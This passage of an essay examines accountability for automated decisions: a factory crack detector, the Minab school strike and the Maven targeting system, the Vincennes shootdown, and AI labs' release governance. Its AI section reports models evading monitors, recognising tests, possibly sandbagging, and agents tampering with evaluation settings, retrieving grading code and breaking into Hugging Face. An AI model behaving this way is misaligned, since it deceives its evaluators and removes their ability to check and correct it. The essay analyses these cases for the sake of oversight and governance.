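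Misplaced blame and a responsibility gap could both occur in a well-run hood factory. Suppose the supplier has tested the detector properly and disclosed that it misses 5% of cracks. The threshold's owner has considered the risk of injury to customers and reasonably accepted that rate, and the operator has checked each hood as trained. A missed crack later injures a customer, and a manager dismisses the operator. The owner should have to explain why the 5% was acceptable, but nobody deserves blame for the crack. Only the manager has clearly done wrong, by dismissing the operator. The customer can still get compensation from the manufacturer without proving fault, and the supplier can add the crack to its training images.

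## Approving military strikes on machine-supplied targets

Unlike a customer cut by a cracked hood, civilians harmed by a mistaken military strike can rarely claim compensation without proving that someone was at fault. It is therefore important that the people who approve a strike catch any mistake beforehand. In the US military, they now rely partly on the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources, suggests and ranks targets, and helps staff plan attacks.

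### From the database to the commander

A planned strike on a building usually starts with a database entry that may be years old. According to the Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) keeps a database of thousands of potential targets, each with a number and an agency responsible for updating its entry. Before the war with Iran, Maven suggested targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Legal advisers review each target, and a commander, usually a three-star general or admiral, approves it.

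US doctrine separates two checks on a target. Vetting tests whether the intelligence is accurate, for example whether a building listed as a naval facility still is one. Validation tests whether attacking the target would serve the commander's aims and comply with the law. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a *Los Angeles Times* investigation, describes vetting as optional. If commanders skip vetting, a lawyer can correctly advise that a naval facility is a lawful target when the building listed as one is a school.

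| Step | What happens | What people at this step may assume |
|---|---|---|
| Database entry | The DIA or the regional command's intelligence staff classify the site | Nothing about the site today, unless someone has looked at recent images |
| Maven | The software ranks the site and supplies coordinates | That the software has organised the data, not that it has verified them |
| Target file | Officers at the regional command check the data and prepare the target | That the entry was probably right when someone wrote it, but not that it still is |
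| Vetting, if a commander asks for it | Intelligence agencies test the evidence | Nothing, because their job is to question the entry |
| Legal review | Lawyers apply the law of war to the facts in the file | That the officers checked those facts |
| Approval | The commander accepts or refuses the target | That the legal advice is sound if the facts are, which leaves the commander to ask who checked them and when |

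*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a final chance to catch mistakes: reviewers normally look at the targets again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice something odd, they can ask for software to compare satellite images pixel by pixel, but a reviewer who has only the old file has little reason to ask.

### The school in Minab

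On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Staff had just told the children to go home because of the war, and parents were arriving to collect them.

The school shares a block with buildings used by the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, which Just Security describes as a lawful military target. The school building was once part of that base. The Washington Post found from satellite images that a wall separated the school from the base by 2015, and that the school had its own entrances by early 2016 and a play area by 2017. The New York Times (2026) also identified a sports field painted on the asphalt and walls painted blue and pink. The DIA still labelled the building a military target in its data when the data reached US Central Command, which runs American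 operations in the Middle East. Officers there used the data to create the coordinates for the strike.

One analyst had noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The Decoder reports that nobody had linked this tool to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. The database dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual entries, and its replacement is years late. Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting its entry. In a letter to the defence secretary, published by the Office of Senator Kaine, a senator complained that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target".

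Old imagery doesn't fully explain this. Staff reportedly used images that were seven years old, which would date them to about 2019. The wall, the entrances and the play area were there by then. If that date is right, a careful look at the images might have raised doubts. An internet search might have done so too, since public listings also showed a school on the site.

In *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Cohen reports for CNN that databases contained warnings that intelligence on potential Iranian targets was severely out of date. Two sources said senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency" because they were rushing to provide targets for the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts were built into the Pentagon's platform for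 developing targets.

Unlike a false alarm on the hood line, a warning that a site's data are old is correct whenever they are, even if the site hasn't changed. Suppose 1% of listed sites stop being military each year. After seven years without an update, about 68 of every 1,000 entries would be wrong. Checking a recent image of each of the 1,000 sites for half an hour would take 500 hours, or one working day for 63 analysts. Under the cost rule, a 7% chance of bombing the wrong building easily justifies a half-hour check. The commanders also had more time than a crew under attack, because the United States and Israel chose when the war would start.

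Staff cuts may have removed other chances to find the school. Allam (2026) reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that the Pentagon launched a strategy in 2022 that called for mapping where civilians are before an attack, and that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. A former official told TribLive that the office lost much of its staff and stopped updating the lists of sites that the military must not strike. But the same official said those lists were already out of date, and the wrong entry for the school was older still, so the cuts didn't create the error.

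### Confirmed facts and unreleased findings

Most of this account comes from unnamed officials. The Pentagon opened a formal investigation and confirmed that civilians had died (NPR, 2026), but *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had still not released its findings in late November.

| Question | What officials have said publicly | What outlets report from unnamed sources or unreleased reviews |
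|---|---|---|
| Who hit the school? | The attack "correlated" with US strikes on the neighbouring base | A US Tomahawk missile hit it because of a targeting mistake |
| Were the data old? | President Trump said it was "possible" | The data were years out of date, and commanders bypassed warnings |
| Did staff cuts matter? | Central Command denied that it had only one person on civilian protection | The cuts contributed |
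| Did AI matter? | AI tools sift data, but humans make the final decisions | In March, officials thought new technology an unlikely cause. In September, Bloomberg reported that investigators had found overreliance on AI |
| Who approved the target? | Nothing | Senior commanders, whom the reports don't name |

The Bloomberg investigation contains the strongest evidence against the software, but some accounts exaggerate that evidence. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises the investigation under a headline that names only AI, although the officials Bloomberg cited also listed flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and staffing cuts. Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the site, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026), but the software could have recommended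 a site that was already on the list rather than finding the building by itself.

The number of deaths is uncertain, but the better counts are close. Within hours of the strike, Iranian reports put it at 40, and by 11 March they put it at 175 or more. CNN later cited a state media figure of 168 children and 14 adults. In April the local prosecutor revised the total to 156, including 120 pupils. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, has since named at least 157 of the dead, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. A UN mission also reported 157 deaths.

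The secrecy has made it harder to prevent another mistake. According to lawmakers, an officer from outside Central Command submitted a report in April, and the command kept it. Cohen's sources say only a handful of officers could see what the people involved had told investigators, even though commanders were still choosing targets in Iran. By early July, the Pentagon hadn't ordered the in-depth review that the DIA usually conducts after a notable strike. One US official said the independent investigation was meant to replace that review, and that the failures went back years and took time to examine. Even so, the military could have told its targeting staff within days to recheck every entry that carried the same warning.

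### Bad data, bad process or too much speed

Albergotti's sources blame the people who maintained the data, not AI. They have a good case about the original error, because the building was a fixed site that had probably been on a list for years, and nobody needed Maven to find it. Maven correctly identified about 60% of objects, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times. That lower accuracy probably didn't matter here because the label came from the database. Albergotti adds that AI might have prevented the strike by comparing old and new images.

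That is plausible, but it doesn't rule out the software as a contributing cause. His article appeared in March, before the reports about bypassed warnings and overreliance on AI. A system that turns an old entry into a ranked target with precise coordinates can make the entry look more thoroughly checked than it was. There is little evidence that Maven has reduced civilian harm. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examined its early use in Somalia and found no evidence of a reduction.

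Other critics argue that speed has made human approval meaningless. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, about one every 86 seconds. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review what they receive. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* quotes a similar concern about automation bias.

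Speed explains only part of what happened in Minab. Staff had reviewed many of the first day's targets long before the war, so the 86-second figure doesn't measure how long anyone spent on the school. They had also approved the building as a target several times in peacetime, without time pressure. A slower approval based on the same file would probably have had the same result. Speed better explains why commanders would bypass a warning, because a plan that requires 1,000 targets on the first day makes them reluctant to send any back.

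Rebecca Crootof, a law professor, argues that the decision process failed. Her explanation fits the reported facts best, because no single mistake was enough to cause the strike. The analyst who saw the change had no way to get it into the database. The reviewers confirmed an entry without getting new evidence, and the commanders could approve it despite a warning. But no one can hold a process accountable, so an investigator still has to find out who designed it, who knew about the missing link and who decided to bypass the warnings. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the Maven project, told the *Los Angeles Times* that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

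Central Command has since tightened its procedures and uses more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). An automated comparison with public maps could help a great deal, because it uses evidence from outside the target database. But if commanders can bypass its warnings, as they reportedly did before, it will only add to the ignored warnings on record. A warning about old data should block approval until a named person has looked at a recent image and recorded what it shows.

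### The USS Vincennes

In an earlier disaster, an American crew had correct data but misread them. On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. About seven minutes later, the crew shot down the airliner with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

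The ship's combat system, Aegis, tracked aircraft by radar and displayed the results to the crew. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's official investigation compared the system's recordings with what the crew remembered. The recordings showed an aircraft climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian code, but crew members had reported a military code associated with F-14 fighters, and then that the aircraft was descending towards the ship. Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that stress had led crew members to fit the data to the attack they expected, which he called "scenario fulfillment".

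The military code probably came from another aircraft. An operator had kept the device that reads these codes pointed at the airport after the airliner departed, so it could have picked up a fighter on the ground. Aegis therefore didn't label the airliner an F-14, but its controls made the operator's mistake easy to make. The large screens in front of the captain also didn't show altitude, so he depended on what people told him. Later analysts have suggested that a change in track numbers added to the confusion. During the flight, the system gave the airliner a new number and assigned the old one to a distant aircraft that was descending, so anyone who asked about the old number would have been given the other aircraft's data.

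| | USS *Vincennes* | Minab |
|---|---|---|
| Data in the system | Correct: a climbing aircraft with a civilian code | Wrong: a school listed as a military building |
| Where the correct information was | On consoles a few feet from the captain | In satellite images, on the internet and in an unlinked note |
| Sign of doubt | An officer said that it might be a commercial aircraft | Database warnings, according to CNN |
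| Time to check | A few minutes | Years before the war, and probably a day or two at the end |
| Most useful remedy | Display altitude and its trend beside each track | Block old entries until someone has checked them |

The captain's mistake is easier to excuse because he thought an aircraft was about to attack his ship, and his crew could have died if he had waited. The commanders in 2026 could have left one fixed building off the list for a day without anyone dying. In both cases, the person approving the strike needed an easy way to see the original evidence and its age. Telling crews to trust the system more, as the *Vincennes* case might suggest, would have made Minab more likely.

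### What the law requires before an attack

The main rule on approving attacks is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military. The United States hasn't ratified the treaty, but it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. Since 2023, the Pentagon's law of war manual has also told commanders to presume that an object is civilian unless the available information indicates otherwise.

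The presumption would have done little to protect the school, because the file indicated a military building. The legal dispute is therefore about what was feasible. A commander's lawyer can argue that a decision must be judged on the information available at the time, and that the 2019 note never reached the commander. But the duty to verify exists because a file may be wrong. The military had access to recent images, and commanders had reportedly been warned that they needed them. Human Rights Watch (2026) argues that the military "clearly did not" take all feasible precautions. If CNN's account of the warnings is accurate, that conclusion seems right.

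The duty also applies to people other than the commander. An officer who prepares the target file helps plan the attack, so they can't leave verification to the person who signs it. A lawyer should ask how old the evidence is before advising on what it shows.

The Pentagon's rules on autonomy add little here. The 2023 Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't define "appropriate" or require a human in the loop in every case. It also applies to weapons that select or engage targets, whereas Maven helps people choose targets for missiles that fly to coordinates. A strike like the one in Minab can comply with the directive because people chose the target, even if nobody checked what was in the building.

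### Punishment and compensation

A breach of the duty to verify is not automatically a crime. For the war crime of attacking civilians, prosecutors generally have to prove that the accused intended to attack them. Someone who honestly believes a school is a naval building lacks that intent, however careless they were. Some international judges have accepted recklessness as enough, which would make ignored warnings important evidence. The UN mission found grounds to believe the Minab strike was a war crime, but that finding requires less proof than a conviction.

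Command responsibility doesn't easily fill the gap. Under this doctrine, a commander can be guilty if they knew or should have known that their forces were committing crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. The doctrine requires a crime by a subordinate, so it doesn't apply if every analyst made an honest mistake. A commander who personally approved the strike would instead have to answer for their own decision. Military law also has lesser charges, such as dereliction of duty, that can cover carelessness.

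Past cases suggest that even these are unlikely. In 1999, the CIA used outdated maps and wrongly identified the Chinese embassy in Belgrade as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. An American air strike then killed three people there. An intelligence officer had doubted the target but failed to stop the strike. The CIA dismissed one employee and reprimanded six. A committee advising the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia tribunal thought it inappropriate to hold the aircrew or senior leaders criminally responsible, because another agency had given them the wrong information. After an American aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015 and killed 42 people, the military disciplined 16 people but charged none with a crime.

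The committee's reasoning is fair to a pilot, who can't investigate a building from the air. It is more troubling when applied to senior leaders, because it lets each agency excuse itself by blaming the one before it. A commander who has been told that the data are old can't rely on that reasoning in the same way.

A state can be responsible even when no individual is guilty. A rule dating from 1907 makes a state responsible for everything its armed forces do and requires it to pay compensation if it breaks the laws of war. This rule suits the Minab case well because nobody has to prove which officer knew what. But the victims still have to show that the state broke the law, and they need a court that can hear the claim. Iran sued the United States over Flight 655 at the International Court of Justice. The two countries settled in 1996, and the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to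 the families of the Iranian victims without admitting liability. One of the treaties Iran relied on has since ended, so a similar case would be harder to bring now.

Crootof has proposed that states compensate civilians harmed in war without anyone having to prove a crime. This would close much of the responsibility gap, at least for payment. It would also give a military a financial reason to update its databases. The proposal would be difficult to adopt because the states that bomb most would have to agree to it.

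### Military suppliers and their limits

Families of people killed on Flight 655 also sued the companies that had built Aegis, and lost. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court held that the government was immune from claims about combat. The court extended this protection to the contractors, reasoning that nobody owes a duty of care to people the military attacks in combat, even if it attacks them by mistake. Courts have since disagreed about how far contractors' protection extends, and the Supreme Court took up the issue in *Hencely v. Fluor*. Iranian families would still face much the same obstacle if they sued Palantir or another supplier.

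Contractors have another defence that even American soldiers may face. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court considered the death of a marine who drowned because his helicopter's escape hatch opened outwards and water pressure held it shut. It held that a contractor isn't liable for a design defect if three conditions are met:

- the government approved reasonably precise specifications
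- the equipment conformed to them
- the supplier warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government didn't.

The first condition may be difficult to apply to software that changes every few weeks, since the government may never have approved the version in use. The last condition gives a supplier a legal reason to disclose weaknesses, much as a safety case would, but *Koohi* protects the supplier from claims by foreign victims whether or not it disclosed them. A supplier of targeting software therefore has less reason than a hospital's software supplier to worry about the people its product harms, and its main concern is keeping its customer.

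A supplier can restrict how the military uses its product. Anthropic, whose AI model Claude was used with Maven, forbids its use in fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use Claude for any lawful purpose. The administration said the company's objections made it a "supply chain risk" and began to replace Claude with rival products. Anthropic sued in March 2026. The Pentagon's best argument is that elected governments, not companies, should decide how to fight wars. The company can reply that it knows what its model can't do reliably, and that a supplier is normally free to refuse a use it considers unsafe.

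Neither of Anthropic's limits would have prevented the strike in Minab, because people approved it. Sources disagree about how much Claude contributed. The Decoder writes that Claude, embedded in Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times reports that Claude helps to identify points of interest but doesn't directly create targets, and Albergotti describes it as summarising documents.

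A limit on autonomous weapons ensures that a person approves each strike, but not that they have evidence to check. A more useful contract term could require Maven to withhold the coordinates of any building whose latest image is more than, say, three months old until an officer has recorded a new check of it. The supplier could build this, but the military would have to choose the age limit, hire enough analysts and decide who may override the block. That person should have to give a written reason and shouldn't be the commander who needs the target.

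## Releasing an AI model on the results of automated tests

A military and its software supplier are separate organisations, so each can refuse what the other wants. But when OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind decides whether to release a new AI model, the same company built the model, its staff interpret the test results, and its executives approve the release. Unlike a physical defect such as a cracked hood, the model can also affect the evidence used to judge it.

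### From test scores to a decision

Before a release, the company runs large sets of automated tests. Some measure dangerous capabilities, such as finding and exploiting unknown security flaws. Others measure behaviour, such as whether the model refuses harmful requests and stays within its permissions. Another model often grades the results, because people can't read tens of thousands of transcripts.

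OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, describes how the company uses scores to reach a decision. OpenAI sets in advance the score that would suggest a model may have crossed a capability threshold. A high score doesn't automatically stop a release, because staff then look at other evidence, such as experts' attempts to get harmful help from the model. The final determination is a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

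Some judgement is unavoidable because the tests only approximate the danger, but judgement also makes a wrong decision hard to prove. Anthropic (2026) admitted in February that concluding a model had not reached its threshold for automating AI research required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

OpenAI sometimes treats a model as having crossed a threshold when it can't rule that out. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that its forthcoming model Astra might have reached "Critical", the highest level in its framework. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that it had. With the right tools, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

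OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra two days later. Under its rules, a Critical rating requires stronger safeguards but doesn't forbid release, so the decision depended on whether the safeguards were good enough. The company limited the most powerful cybersecurity functions to a small group of trusted testers. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), this also prevents some legitimate defensive work.

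### Who advises, decides and can object

The three companies divide these jobs differently. The table draws on OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, in force since July), and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025).

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who advises | The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders | Staff experts, who draft a risk report that colleagues criticise | Staff, who prepare a safety case if the model reaches a critical capability level |
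| Who decides | The chief executive or someone the chief executive designates | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The "appropriate governance function" |
| Who oversees the decision | A board committee on safety and security | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, usually after the decision | Internal governance bodies |
| How staff can object | Through the company's policy on raising concerns | Through reports of breaches, which can be anonymous | The framework sets out no procedure |

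Anthropic's policy makes it clearest who is answerable. The board and the Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, must approve a risk report in advance if the case for going ahead relies heavily on rivals' models posing similar risks. But the Responsible Scaling Officer also proposes changes to the policy, interprets it and receives some complaints about breaches. Complaints about the officer can go to a board member, which helps, but it would be better if someone else interpreted the policy.

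At OpenAI, the advisers and the decision-maker are separate, but outsiders can't easily tell whether the chief executive followed the advice. The 2025 framework didn't name the advisory group's members, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*. OpenAI could let outsiders compare the advice with the decision by publishing the group's recommendation with each release.

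OpenAI's board has more power than the company's framework alone suggests. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained a commitment that directors would consider only the company's mission in safety and security decisions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, calls this the most important concession. The board's safety committee can also halt a release. Google DeepMind's framework is the hardest to use for assigning responsibility, because the "governance function" it refers to could be almost anyone.

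### When another model does the grading

A model that grades transcripts might favour those it wrote. Anthropic tested this by telling Claude models that Claude had written a transcript and checking whether they rated it more highly. *Section 4b*, a summary of part of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that an earlier model, Haiku 4.5, showed measurable favouritism, but that the effect was below 0.2 points on a ten-point scale for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. A bias that small would matter only for results near the pass mark.

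A grader that detects less of what a new model does is a bigger problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, describes a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Suppose the older model misbehaved 100 times and the monitor caught 80 cases. If the new model got 40 flags, it could have misbehaved 50 times with the monitor catching the same share, or 100 times with the monitor catching only 40% of cases.

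| | Times the model misbehaves | Share the monitor catches | Flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 100 | 80% | 80 |
| New model, if it behaves better | 50 | 80% | 40 |
| New model, if it is only harder to monitor | 100 | 40% | 40 |

The second explanation is plausible. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, which the company's monitors read. When testers asked it to carry out certain sabotage tasks, it sometimes evaded the monitors. For each new model, the company should therefore plant known violations, as a factory plants cracked hoods, to measure what share the monitors catch, and publish that share beside the number of flags.

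A test this large can also miss rare failures. If a particular failure never occurred in 54,000 tasks, its true rate could be as high as one in 18,000, with 95% confidence. At that rate, a model that carried out ten million similar tasks a day would fail in that way more than 500 times a day.

Nineteen days after releasing Astra, OpenAI corrected the model's scores on a health test because it had misconfigured the evaluation. An outsider who reran a sample of the tests before release might have caught the mistake.

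### When the model recognises the test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. If it always behaves well in tests it recognises,

measured rate of misbehaviour = (1 − share of tests recognised) × actual rate.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real tasks but recognises 90% of tests and behaves well in those. Its measured rate of misbehaviour will be 0.1%. If its successor misbehaves in 2% of real tasks but recognises 98% of tests, its measured rate will be 0.04%. The successor would look more than twice as safe in testing, even though it misbehaves twice as often in real tasks. Evaluators can't simply correct for this, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

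OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this awareness than GPT-6 Astra, according to the findings Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. He argues that similar test scores therefore indicate the company is losing ground. That is possible, but recognising a test doesn't prove that a model behaves differently in it, so the safer conclusion is that good scores are weaker evidence of good behaviour. Transformer reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had already written of GPT-6 Astra that low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence" either way.

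Capability tests have a similar weakness. A high score is good evidence that a model can do something dangerous, but a low score, which favours release, could mean that the model deliberately underperformed. OpenAI acknowledged that if Astra did this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". The company's framework sensibly treats a capability score as the minimum the model can do.

In July 2026, AI agents interfered with the testing system. OpenAI's account, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), describes five agents that ran commands on the company's research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. The same month, OpenAI agents in a security test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated the break-in and concluded that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to learn how the test was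 scored.

OpenAI paused some frontier training while it strengthened its controls. It now requires new models to pass alignment tests before staff can use them widely. These are real no-go decisions that required some sacrifice. But the break-in happened during testing, so a check that applies only to public releases would have come too late to prevent it.

Anthropic's policy recommends that companies consider whether models have manipulated key evidence if AI systems come to do much of the research behind a risk assessment. At a minimum, a company should keep the grading code and original logs where the model under test can't access them, and have people check a random sample of transcripts.

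### What the EU code and state laws require

The safety and security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) divides responsibility for severe risks within a company into four parts. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it.

| Responsibility | What it involves | Who might hold it |
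|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company assesses and reduces risk | A board committee |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and responding to serious incidents | The heads of research and product |
| Support and monitoring | Helping the owners and checking their work | A chief risk officer who doesn't also run research or product development |
| Assurance | Telling the board whether the process is adequate | The head of internal audit or an outside assessor |

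Companies must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and let employees challenge decisions about risk. These requirements nearly meet the conditions for a meaningful sign-off. The separation in the third row is particularly useful because a head of product who wants to launch shouldn't be the only person checking whether the launch is safe.

Under OpenAI's governance framework, OpenAI Ireland Limited must comply with the code, and its board oversees the risks for EU purposes. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with California's law. Regulators therefore know which company to pursue, but the framework doesn't specify whether the Irish directors can keep a model out of Europe. Without that power, they would be responsible for a decision that executives elsewhere made.

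The code requires a company to send the EU's AI Office a report on the model, but the company doesn't need approval to release it. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and to fine one that refuses.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report on each new frontier model and notify the state of critical safety incidents. It also protects employees who report serious dangers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar requirements. The legislature originally voted to ban the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated amendments that removed the ban. Both laws leave the release decision to the company, which can face penalties if it breaks its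 published framework.

### What an independent evaluator can change

SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks, examined GPT-6.2 Astra before its release on 17 November (SecureBio, *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 October | SecureBio received access |
| 30 October | It delivered preliminary findings |
| 6 November | It received updated versions |
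| 13 November | It delivered its final report |
| 17 November | OpenAI released the model |

One test measured whether the model would help evade the checks that companies run on orders for synthetic DNA. With OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, an early version refused only 2.1% of these requests, while earlier models had refused them all. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused them all. Versions with the full safeguards had refused throughout, so the flaw might never have reached ordinary users, but it would have mattered if someone had bypassed the filters.

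The outside check improved the model, but SecureBio depended on OpenAI for access and could only advise. Under OpenAI's framework, the company "may" seek outside input. The EU code normally requires independent evaluation, with exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for companies that can't find a qualified evaluator.

Anthropic requires outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a model that passes the company's threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits important information. The Trust can also request a review, and it approves the choice of reviewers, who can't have a financial interest in the company. Anthropic asks reviewers to publish their comments within 30 days but doesn't yet promise to wait for them before deciding. The comments may therefore come too late to prevent a mistaken release, though they can still improve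 later decisions.

### Whether someone outside should decide

The companies have a reasonable case for making release decisions themselves, at least for now. They know their models best and can change a safeguard within days. Outside institutions may not be ready to decide. In June, the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticised OpenAI's proposal for federal rules for relying on evaluation methods and certified assessors that don't yet exist. Without them, a regulator would have to accept the company's figures or delay releases without good evidence.

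Anthropic also argues that if careful companies pause while others continue, the least careful will set the pace of development. Its original policy committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. In February 2026, the company replaced this with narrower commitments, some of which depend on what its rivals do. OpenAI had already announced in 2025 that it would consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had released a similar one, according to Fortune (2025).

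Each company's reasoning may be sound, but if they all follow it, none of them will stop. This is the strongest reason to have someone outside the companies decide, and the companies partly accept it. Anthropic thinks it would probably be best for third parties to judge whether developers' safety arguments are adequate. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* argues that representative government should decide how society manages these risks.

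Critics also doubt that a company can judge its own evidence fairly when a launch is worth a lot of money. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned by early October 2026 and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when needed. The pause after the July break-in supports that reply. Robinson's criticism deserves weight because outsiders rely on the reports he oversaw, though it doesn't show that any particular release was wrong.

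Three proposals in the US Congress would let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), but none had become law by 4 December. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft, would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

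Government approval would help most if officials had their own evidence. An agency that only read and signed the company's report would be like Detroit's second examiner, who looked at the same two faces as the first. The agency's evaluators could work inside the company, where they could inspect the original logs, rerun tests and see how models behave before release, when the July incidents happened. They might grow too close to company staff, so the agency should rotate them and pay them itself.

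An approval requirement could let a company blame the government for a model that later causes harm. The SAFE AI draft's liability rule would reduce this risk, because the developer would still have to pay. The agency should also publish its reasons, the tests it ran itself and the name of the official who approved the release.
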